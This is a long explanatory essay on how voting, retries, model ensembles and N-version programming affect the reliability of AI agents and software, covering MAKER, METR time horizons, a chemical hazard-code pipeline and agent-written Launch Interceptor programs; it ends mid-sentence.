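The calculation assumes that all moves are equally hard and that votes are independent, and a single exception can ruin the task. Suppose that on just one move, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With a required lead of three, the right answer wins that vote 23% of the time, so the whole run succeeds at most 23% of the time. Requiring a larger lead lowers the chance further, because voting favours the more common answer. With a lead of ten, the right answer would win only 2% of the time.

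Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues looked for repeated errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves. The model got no move wrong both times. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a sample that size could miss a problem affecting 0.03% of moves, or about 300 moves in the full puzzle. The completed run is much better evidence for this puzzle, since it included every move.

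The full run contained some shared errors. If every move had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Both were wrong on many more moves when the researchers allowed long replies and used software that repaired bad formatting. Discarding suspect replies removed some of these shared errors, and its main benefit was to make the votes less dependent on each other. It barely changed the average error rate because long replies were rare, even though about 10% of those over 700 tokens were wrong.

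Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some replies the model mistook the first disk in a list for the top one, so it moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which was at the bottom of a stack of eleven. Two of the wrong replies printed in the paper gave this move but wrote the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as different answers. This split helped the right answer. The right answer's lead also kept growing when the researchers drew more votes afterwards.

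All the votes came from one model reading the same prompt. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using different models and rewording the prompt between votes so that a quirk in how a model reads one wording doesn't affect every vote. They didn't need either measure for this puzzle.

### A known rule and uniform moves

The prompt supplied the rule for solving the puzzle, so the model never had to work it out, and a few lines of ordinary code could have followed the rule without error. Meyerson and colleagues respond to this objection by saying that they wanted to test execution separately from planning, and that the rule is the one models most often suggest when they aren't given one. Their company, Cognizant, makes the same distinction in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), which describes MAKER as carrying out a known plan.

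That reply justifies the experiment, but it doesn't show that the method works on less tidy tasks. Voting is unusually easy in this puzzle because each move has one right answer, matching replies are easy to recognise, and the current position and previous move contain everything needed for the next decision. The researchers could also measure *p* in advance because they knew the right answer to every move.

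A second system begins to address planning by having agents decide for themselves, by vote, how to split a multiplication problem into simpler ones. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit ones. This goes further than following a supplied rule, but multiplication still has exact answers, and the problems were far shorter than the puzzle. A theoretical follow-up, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), treats MAKER as an example of a more general principle for making agent networks reliable, but its mathematics covers deterministic checks rather than random votes, so it gives only indirect support.

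In many real tasks, an early decision changes the meaning of later ones. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives the example of sales tax, where a wrong classification of a product can lead to wrong conclusions about which country's rules, tax rate and exemptions apply. A vote on the tax rate would not fix this, since every voter would start from the same wrong classification. In the 95 failed agent runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines, the median distance between an error's origin and its symptom was five recorded hops. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and passed it to another agent, which acted on it.

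### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Most agents work through long tasks without a vote at each step. If such a task is a chain of required steps, and the risk of failure is the same for each minute of work, an agent's success rate should fall by half each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested this idea on data from METR, a research organisation that times humans on software, cybersecurity and other tasks and then gives the same tasks to agents. METR reports a 50% time horizon for each agent, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. With a constant failure rate, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

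$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length then squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon only about one seventieth of it.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5 later fitted much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. In a statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR warned that it had too few long tasks to put a firm upper limit on the model's 50% horizon. But that horizon would have to be as low as 84 minutes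 to give the predicted ratio.

Variation between tasks could explain the gap even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose that 40% of tasks are hard, and an agent's success rate on them halves with every 30 minutes of task length, while the other 60% are easy, and its success rate on them halves only every 18 hours. On 27-minute tasks, the agent completes 54% of the hard ones and 98% of the easy ones, or 80% overall. On tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, it completes almost none of the hard ones and 83% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. This invented mixture reproduces both Opus 4.5's 80% horizon and its 50% horizon.

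Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. In February 2026 he abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found a falling failure rate for every model. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that one can't tell from such curves whether the rate falls during a task. If METR's standard curve describes the data and the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the same curve, and so can tasks on which the failure rate rises.

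Zhao's fits to METR's original data imply ratios of 0.27 for o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5, fairly close to Ord's prediction. But in METR's later release, nine of the ten leading models have ratios of 0.25 or less, which suggests that low ratios are common.

Running the same task several times tests whether an agent's failure rate is constant. If it is, completing a 30-minute task twice is as likely as completing a 60-minute task once, because both require an hour without failure. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. The task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of four on half the tasks should therefore be four times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, so agents are more consistent on a given task than a constant failure rate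 predicts.

Errors may build up and make failure more likely as a task goes on, or human working time may be only a loose measure of a task's difficulty for an agent. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations. In the later release, Zhao's evidence against a constant rate disappears for all ten leading models if the analysis includes only tasks with directly measured human times.

*On economics of A(S)I agents*, a forum post, argues that dividing a long task among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at a high failure rate. Starting again is a disadvantage only if the failure rate falls as an agent works through a task, and the horizon curves don't establish that. In MAKER, starting afresh for each move helped because it kept earlier reasoning out of the prompt.

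Retrying helps less when tasks differ in difficulty. In the invented mixture, an agent completes half of the tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes. If all those tasks were equally hard, a second attempt would raise the success rate to 75%, assuming that something could recognise a successful attempt. In the mixture it raises the rate to only 58%, because most of the failures are on hard tasks that the agent will almost certainly fail again. METR's data show a similar pattern. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

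## Three models voting on chemical hazard statements

An agent that retries failed tasks tends to fail on the same ones again, so a designer may prefer to combine answers from different models. Tunctürk and colleagues tried this in a system that looks up the hazards of chemicals. Voting corrected almost all of the weakest model's mistakes, but the best model made no mistakes on its own.

### From a substance to its hazard codes

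Chemical suppliers in the EU describe dangers with standard hazard statements, each with a code. Sigma-Aldrich's safety data sheet *Acetone* (2023) lists H225 (highly flammable liquid and vapour), H319 (causes serious eye irritation) and H336 (may cause drowsiness or dizziness). The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) publishes the codes for each substance on its website.

The system is a chain of three agents. Its input is a line of text that encodes a substance's molecular structure. A research agent finds the substance's ECHA page, a capture agent turns the page into images, and a safety agent reads the images and returns the hazard statement codes. The researchers replaced the single safety agent with three, built on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Qwen is a small open-weight model of the kind that organisations run on their own machines to save money or protect data. All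 three read the same saved page.

An answer is correct only if it contains exactly the codes that ECHA lists. The vote keeps each code that a majority of the responding models report. Suppose one model leaves out acetone's H319 and another leaves out H336. Both answers are wrong, but each code still has two votes, so the combined answer is right. The combined answer omits a code only when at least two models omit it.

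The researchers submitted nine substances ten times each. No model failed on the two substances with a single code. On the seven substances with several codes, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70.

That one failure was on acetone, when a server error stopped Gemini from answering. The system then kept only the codes that both remaining models reported, so it dropped a correct code that Qwen had omitted. *LLM-supported document separation for printed reviews from zbMATH Open* (2026) describes a three-model vote that uses the best model's answer when no two models agree. A similar rule for disagreements between two models would have returned GPT-5-mini's correct answer.

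### When a vote beats its best member

On a yes-or-no question, a three-way vote differs from its best member only when the other two both disagree with that member. Let the best member fail with probability *a* and the others with probabilities *b* and *c*, all independently. The vote corrects the best member when it is wrong and the others are right, which has probability $a(1-b)(1-c)$. The vote overrules a correct answer from the best member when the other two are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)bc$. Voting is better if corrections are more common than these harmful overrulings, or

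$$\frac{a}{1-a} > \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The vote therefore beats its best member only if that member's odds of failure exceed the product of the other two members' odds. Gemini's odds were 7 to 62, or 0.113, and Qwen's were 30 to 40, or 0.75. Their product is 0.085, so voting would be the better choice only if GPT-5-mini failed on more than about 7.8% of requests with several codes.

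This explains why voting protects against the weakest model without improving on the best. If GPT-5-mini never fails and the other two fail independently, the vote fails on 4.3% of these requests. That is a tenth of Qwen's failure rate and less than half of Gemini's, but still higher than GPT-5-mini's.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the more general rule for independent yes-or-no judgments. Each member's vote should have a weight proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the member's accuracy. If three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best member's weight exceeds the other two weights combined, so the group should follow that member. A majority vote would be right only 67.3% of the time. If the weakest member improves to 65%, a majority vote becomes the best rule and is right 71.9%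 of the time.

Members of similar quality can easily meet this condition and still gain little, because their errors overlap. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers with accuracies of 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been about 94% accurate, but it was 87.7% accurate. All three classifiers used the same underlying model, and only 24–30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it.

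Larger groups don't necessarily do better. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions. A vote among twelve of the models was right on 88.0% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 88.3% at about a tenth of the cost. The best possible committee had four members and reached 89.4% at about three times the cost of the best single model, but the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results.

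### Three joint failures predicted, none observed

The 8% threshold is based on the assumption that Gemini and Qwen fail independently. If so, they would be expected to fail together in about three of the 70 runs, but they never did. Tunctürk and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the two models have different weaknesses.

Qwen failed in all ten runs on three substances and in none on the other four. Gemini's seven failures were all on one substance. If that substance had been one of Qwen's three, the two models would have failed together in seven runs instead of none. The chance of this overlap was 3/7, so the predicted three joint failures are a weighted average of seven and zero.

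The threshold depends heavily on this overlap. If Gemini and Qwen never fail together, they never outvote a correct GPT-5-mini, so voting helps as long as GPT-5-mini sometimes fails where both of them succeed. If Gemini fails only where Qwen also fails, and GPT-5-mini's failures are independent of theirs, GPT-5-mini would have to fail about 15% of the time before voting helped.

### From component tests to a system interval

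A model with zero failures in 70 runs may still fail sometimes, so any estimate of its failure rate needs a starting assumption, known as a prior. Tunctürk and colleagues try a range of priors and report the resulting range of estimates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) developed this method for single models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*.

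Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten flips. A prior works like extra, imaginary flips. Adding between one and three heads and between one and three tails gives estimates from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29% to 43%. (The paper prints 31% to 38%, which leaves out the most lopsided combinations.)

For substances with several codes, the method gives failure rates of 0.03–2.6% for GPT-5-mini, 10.2–12.9% for Gemini and 42.3–43.7% for Qwen. The researchers combine these figures in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which failures cause which others, with a probability attached to each. They first calculate the chance that at least two models fail, using the three lower figures and then the three upper ones. This gives 4.3% and 6.8%. If the vote counter fails with probability *v*, the failure rate becomes

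$$v + (1-v)\,P(\text{at least two models fail})$$

With *v* set to 0.1%, the range is 4.4–6.9%. The corresponding range for single-code substances is 0.1–3.4%. Finally, the researchers weight these ranges by the operational profile, the mix of requests in use. They assume 20% of requests concern substances with one code and 80% concern substances with several, which gives an overall range of 3.6–6.2%.

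| Configuration | Failure rate | Chance of ten requests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05–3.6% | 69–99.5% |
| Gemini alone | 8.2–12.6% | 26–42% |
| Qwen alone | 34–38% | 0.9–1.6% |
| Vote, calculated from the models' separate results | 3.6–6.2% | 53–70% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1.2–5.0% | 60–89% |

The two intervals for the vote overlap, so the calculation is consistent with the data. But both intervals come from the same runs, so the overlap does not show that the calculation can predict results on new substances. The calculated interval is higher mainly because the calculation predicts joint failures that did not occur.

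The network also simplifies the vote by counting every request on which two models fail as a system failure, although voting code by code can still give the right answer when two models omit different codes. This simplification made no difference here, because Gemini returned no codes whenever it failed. But the network also leaves out the fallback to two models, and that fallback caused the vote's only failure.

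### Vote-counter failures and common causes

To see which assumptions matter, the researchers recalculated the vote's failure rate with different values for vote-counter failure and for the common-cause share in the beta-factor model. These are the results for four of the five shares that they tried:

| Common-cause share | Counter never fails | Fails on 0.1% | Fails on 1% | Fails on 5% | Fails on 10% |
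|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5–6.1% | 3.6–6.2% | 4.4–7.1% | 8.3–10.8% | 13.1–15.5% |
| 10% | 3.5–6.2% | 3.6–6.3% | 4.4–7.1% | 8.3–10.9% | 13.1–15.6% |
| 50% | 3.5–6.5% | 3.6–6.6% | 4.5–7.5% | 8.3–11.2% | 13.1–15.9% |
| 100% | 3.5–7.1% | 3.6–7.2% | 4.5–8.1% | 8.3–11.8% | 13.1–16.4% |

The vote is barely better than Gemini alone, whose range is 8.2–12.6%, if the counter fails on 5% of requests, and worse if it fails on 10%. Adding more models wouldn't help, since every answer would still pass through the same counter.

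These failure rates for the counter are assumed, not measured. A short program that tallies standard codes should fail on far fewer than 5% of requests. But the rule for combining answers includes its fallback, and if the acetone error counts against that rule, the rule failed in 1 of 90 runs, about ten times the 0.1% in the main calculation.

The common-cause share appears to have almost no effect only because the model defines it as a fraction of the failures of the best member, GPT-5-mini, which fails so rarely that even a share of 100% adds little. The table therefore does not show the effect of overlap between Gemini's and Qwen's failures, which matters much more. If Gemini's difficult substance had been one of Qwen's three, their joint failures would have made the vote fail in seven of the 70 runs. With the assumed mix of requests, the failure rate would have been 8%, higher than any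 figure in the first two columns.

### Errors that all three models receive

If the research agent opens the page for the wrong substance, all three safety agents can read it perfectly and vote unanimously for the wrong codes. If the two earlier agents deliver the wrong page on 5% of requests, and the vote can't correct this, the pipeline's reliability can't exceed 95%, however many safety agents vote. The models in the experiment read saved pages, so it measured only the reading step, and its intervals don't cover these errors. Preventing them would take a separate lookup or a check that the page matches the requested substance.

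Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a human reviewer, though they did not test this. A reviewer who sees only disagreements would miss any error that all the models made from the wrong page. With these three models, the reviewer would also have to check more than half of the requests about substances with several codes, since the models that answered disagreed in 37 of the 70 such runs, mostly because of Qwen.

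### Nine substances are not 267 independent tests

The intervals treat the 267 valid model runs as independent tests, although the runs cover only nine substances. Repeating a run shows whether a model's answer varies, but gives little evidence of how the model will do on other substances. Qwen gave the same result, right or wrong, every time it read a given page, so its 70 runs on substances with several codes provide only about seven independent results.

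Other tasks show similar patterns. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Treating the runs as independent made the intervals for new problems about half as wide as they should have been. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked models to judge the same answers ten times. On the easier half of their benchmark, ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

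Tunctürk and colleagues repeated their analysis with each substance as one test. GPT-5-mini then failed on none of the seven substances with several codes, Gemini on one and Qwen on three. Over the whole mix, the interval for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–33.5% and the calculated interval for the vote to 4.8–40.7%. These intervals overlap too much to tell whether the vote is worse than the best model.

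GPT-5-mini's perfect record on seven substances doesn't show that its failure rate is below the threshold at which voting starts to help, roughly 8%. A model that fails on 8% of such substances would still get all seven right 56% of the time.

The researchers also chose the nine substances for convenience, and some of the classifications may have been in the models' training data. The prompt told the models not to rely on prior knowledge of them, but there was no way to enforce this.

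The mix of requests is also uncertain, because the researchers chose the 20% share of single-code substances without usage data. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widens the vote's original interval from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. A company could replace the assumed mix with one from its own records, but the system would have to sort requests before knowing how many codes each substance has. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sorting by a feature visible in the request, such as molecular size.

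## The Launch Interceptor experiment and its repeat with coding agents

Voting can also protect against mistakes in software. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write a program from the same specification, the document that describes what it must do. The system runs every version on each input and takes a majority vote on the outputs. The method relies on different teams making different mistakes, since copies of a single program would all have the same bugs. Because the versions are finished programs rather than fresh answers from a model, researchers can run them all on a million inputs and count how often they fail together.

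### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the specification of the Launch Interceptor Program, part of an imaginary missile defence system. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

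The students worked alone. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and every student got a different set so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all the programs. The researchers then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared the 241 values a version produced with those of a well-tested reference program and counted any difference as a failure.

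The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 702 inputs. If version *i* fails with probability $p_i$ and all failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$$

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this formula predicts about 127 such inputs in the million. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. Two of the inputs each caused eight versions to fail.

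Voting would still have helped a lot. The counts of joint failures imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail on 37 inputs on average, one-nineteenth as many as a single version. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail on only about one input.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot the second case. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another failed on 37 of the same inputs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared at both universities, so a common background doesn't explain them.

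### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and several of his former students at UCLA blamed the result on casual programming and inadequate testing. They also argued that the six-page specification left programs less room to differ than the 64-page one in their own latest experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the longer specification left less room, because it prescribed the algorithms. They added that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.

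The UCLA group's main evidence was that it found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance testing. This doesn't establish independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as many did in the 1986 experiment. NASA provided stronger evidence by having four universities write 20 versions of another program, using a method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the resulting study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected independence. In that study, a three-way vote lowered the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

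Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong result only if two versions make the same error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a majority has still failed to do its job. Which view is right depends on the application. A railway system in Gothenburg runs two programs and turns the signals red when they disagree, so a disagreement is safe. The objection matters little for the Launch Interceptor Program, where nearly every output is true or false and two wrong values therefore agree. Voting separately on each of the 241 values gave the same results as before.

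Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence can greatly overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique is useless. The overstatement matters most for systems such as airliners, where regulators accept about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

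### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Of all the versions that programmers might write from a specification, let θ(*x*) be the share that fail on input *x*. A random version then fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ(*x*) over all inputs.

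Now pick two versions at random. On a given input *x*, both fail with probability θ(*x*)², because the two picks are separate. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than independence predicts, however rarely each version fails.

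Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy, each causing 0.1% of versions to fail, and the other 1% are hard, each causing half of versions to fail. The average version then fails on 0.6% of inputs. If versions failed independently, two of them would both fail on 0.0036% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.25%, about 70 times as many. The second version fails on 42% of the inputs on which the first fails, because most of those inputs are hard. A majority vote among three versions fails on 0.50% of inputs, barely better than a single version, although it would fail on only 0.011% if failures were independent.

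The students' programs show the same effect, but more weakly. A second version picked at random fails on about 1.8% of the inputs on which the first one fails, compared with 0.07% of all inputs.

Adding versions may reduce failures only slowly, or even increase them. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on 0.02% of inputs, and no more than a tenth of the versions fail on any one input. If failures were independent, a vote among five versions would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs, but in this example it takes seventeen versions to reach that rate. When more than half of all possible versions fail on an input, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong on it. If 60% of versions failed on the hard inputs in the earlier example, instead of half, a single version would fail on 0.7% of all inputs and a very large vote would fail on 1%.

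### Making the versions different on purpose

If inputs that are hard for one way of writing a program are easy for another, mixing the two should reduce the overlap. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this case. With θ<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and θ<sub>B</sub>(*x*) for versions written by methods A and B,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

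The covariance measures how far the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independence predicts. If each method has its own hard 1% of inputs, with no overlap, joint failures occur on only 0.0011% of inputs, about a third of the independent prediction. But the methods must differ a great deal to get a rate this low. If they share just half of their hard inputs, joint failures occur on 0.126% of inputs, which is half the rate for two versions written by the same method but still 35 times the independent prediction.

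*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes between letting teams differ naturally and forcing them to differ, for example by requiring different programming languages. Neither approach guarantees a good result. *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) points out that the two models describe the average over randomly chosen pairs of versions. A specific pair can do much better or worse, so the team still has to test it.

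### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Writing three versions costs roughly three times as much as writing one, which long confined the method mostly to safety-critical systems. Coding agents, which write and test programs with little help, have made extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They ran 23 models in five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and asked each model for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust.

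The agents received the original specification, and their programs again had to pass 200 random tests. Of the 69 attempts, 48 succeeded, and most of the others produced no program. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs.

| | 27 student programs | 48 agent programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
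| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Most programs defeated by a single input | 8 | 18 |
| Average failures of a three-way vote | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but voting helped them much less, making failures only three times rarer, compared with 19 times for the students' programs. Counting every pair of programs that failed on the same input gives about 550 times the number expected under independence for the agents and about 36 times for the students. The count of joint failures, 429 for the agents and 1,255 for the students, makes the agents' excess over independence look smaller than the students' because it treats an input on which two programs failed the same as one on which eighteen did.

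### One mistake in eighteen programs

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that 11,844 never failed and that the average was 130.99 failures per group. Both figures follow exactly if the agents' joint failures came from 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs and two others sharing a separate set of ten failures.

The shared mistake affects two of the 15 conditions, which require the program to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

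The mistake occurred in all three programming languages. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This makes sense because the agents had misunderstood the geometry before the choice of language made any difference.

The average program failed 387 times, 157 times because of the shared mistake and 230 because of other faults. Voting removed nearly all of the 230 failures but reduced the 157 only to 131. About nine tenths of the 230 come from the worst program, so voting mainly protected against picking that program. Adding more programs to the vote would reduce the shared failures only slowly. On the 419 inputs, 37.5% of the programs fail, and a vote fails 31% of the time with three randomly chosen programs and 27% with five.

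Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including all 11 that Codex produced, and no vote could do better than one of these. But they are hard to identify in advance. For example, a program with the circle mistake has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A single program picked at random has a 56% chance of being one that never failed, while a vote among three picked at random has a 68% chance of never failing.

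With a trusted reference program, about 11,000 random tests would expose the circle mistake 99% of the time, and extra testing would be a better use of effort than voting. Without a reference program, a team can still compare its versions, because a disagreement shows at least one is wrong. Comparing two versions wouldn't reveal the circle mistake if both contained it, as 14% of randomly chosen pairs do.

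### Hard requirements and ambiguous ones

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their evidence only partly supports this, because a requirement can be hard to implement without being ambiguous. For example, whether three points fit inside a circle has one clear answer, but the agents used the wrong formula.

The researchers found ambiguity in two conditions about angles. The specification allows two ways of measuring an angle, which are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when the program compares numbers with limited precision. The ambiguity explains very little of the overlap, since only ten of the 429 joint failures fell outside the 419 inputs. Knight and Leveson likewise thought that none of the students' shared faults came from ambiguity. They had taken the specification from an earlier project and corrected the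 ambiguities found in that project.

Specifications that nobody has corrected in this way could cause more trouble. Suppose a shop asks three agents to write refund software but doesn't say whether refunds include delivery charges. If all three make the same wrong guess, the vote will be unanimous and wrong. Writing more versions won't help, but asking the shop what it wants might. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written versions for its 777 because they would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way to catch errors in requirements. Airbus did use them in its A320, A330 and A340.

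### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

An experiment with one specification can't show which kind of variety helps most. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming contest problems, each with a clear specification and only one correct behaviour. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages and from three kinds of prompt. One prompt only asked for a solution, another told the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional approach.

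The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests and combined the rest into groups of three or five. They counted a solution or group as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single solutions to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The figure of 0.88 is surprisingly high, given that only about 68% of the retained solutions passed every test. The researchers averaged over problems rather than solutions, which may explain the difference.

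The gain of 0.03 with five versions is 44% of what independent failures would have given. This share shows more clearly than reliability itself how much each kind of variety contributed:

| Group of solutions | Share of the independent gain, three versions | Share of the independent gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| At least two models | 44% | 44% |
| Same language | 37% | 37% |
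| At least two languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same prompt | 41% | 42% |
| At least two prompts | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped somewhat, and mixing prompts made almost no difference, even though one prompt asked for unusual solutions. Assigning a different algorithm to each agent would apply Littlewood and Miller's idea more directly, but neither this study nor the one by Ron and colleagues did so.

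Programs that fail on different inputs can still contain the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty solutions by hand. On one problem, which asked how values on a grid were connected, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these solutions made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of how the values were arranged.

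The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. On these, 72% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than independence predicts, compared with 66% on ordinary tests. Some of this overlap arises because the prediction from independence treats all tests as equally hard. The overlap can still do harm, because differences in difficulty cause joint failures in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

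Some combinations of models were much better than others. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59% of the independent gain with three versions and 69% with five. But the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone. The study did not include the largest frontier models, so other combinations might do better. Nogueira and colleagues recommend measuring the strongest single model before paying for several versions.

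## Sixty-seven models and the limit on combining them

Nogueira and colleagues recommend measuring the strongest single model, which sets the score a group has to beat. How much a group could improve on that score depends on the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every member gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this rate for pools of up to 67 models from 21 providers and found that combining models rarely beats using the best one.

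### Routers, votes and cascades

A router sends each question to the model it predicts will do best. This takes less computation than a vote, which needs an answer from every model, but the router has to choose before any model has answered. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) describes several designs. Some routers predict each model's chance of being right, while others find the most similar questions in a training set and copy the choice that worked there.

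A cascade starts with a cheap model and uses an expensive one only if the first answer looks unreliable. In Chen's cascade, GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and questions on which its answers disagreed went to Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5-nano alone was right on 74.8% of questions and Opus on 92.1%. The cascade was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than sending the same number of randomly chosen questions to Opus. When Chen added noise to the measure of agreement, the advantage shrank to about one point.

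The main benefit of a cascade is lower cost. A cascade that detected GPT-5-nano's errors perfectly would match Opus's accuracy by sending Opus only 18.8% of the questions, since 0.748 + 0.188 × 0.921 = 0.921. This assumes that Opus is as accurate on those questions as on the rest, which is optimistic because they probably include the hardest ones.

### A ceiling on choosing among answers

Routers, votes and cascades all return an answer that one of the members gave. When every member is wrong, they have no right answer to return, so

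$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - P(\text{all members wrong})$$

A perfect selector, an imagined chooser that picks a right answer whenever any member gives one, reaches this limit exactly. Subtracting the accuracy of the best single member gives

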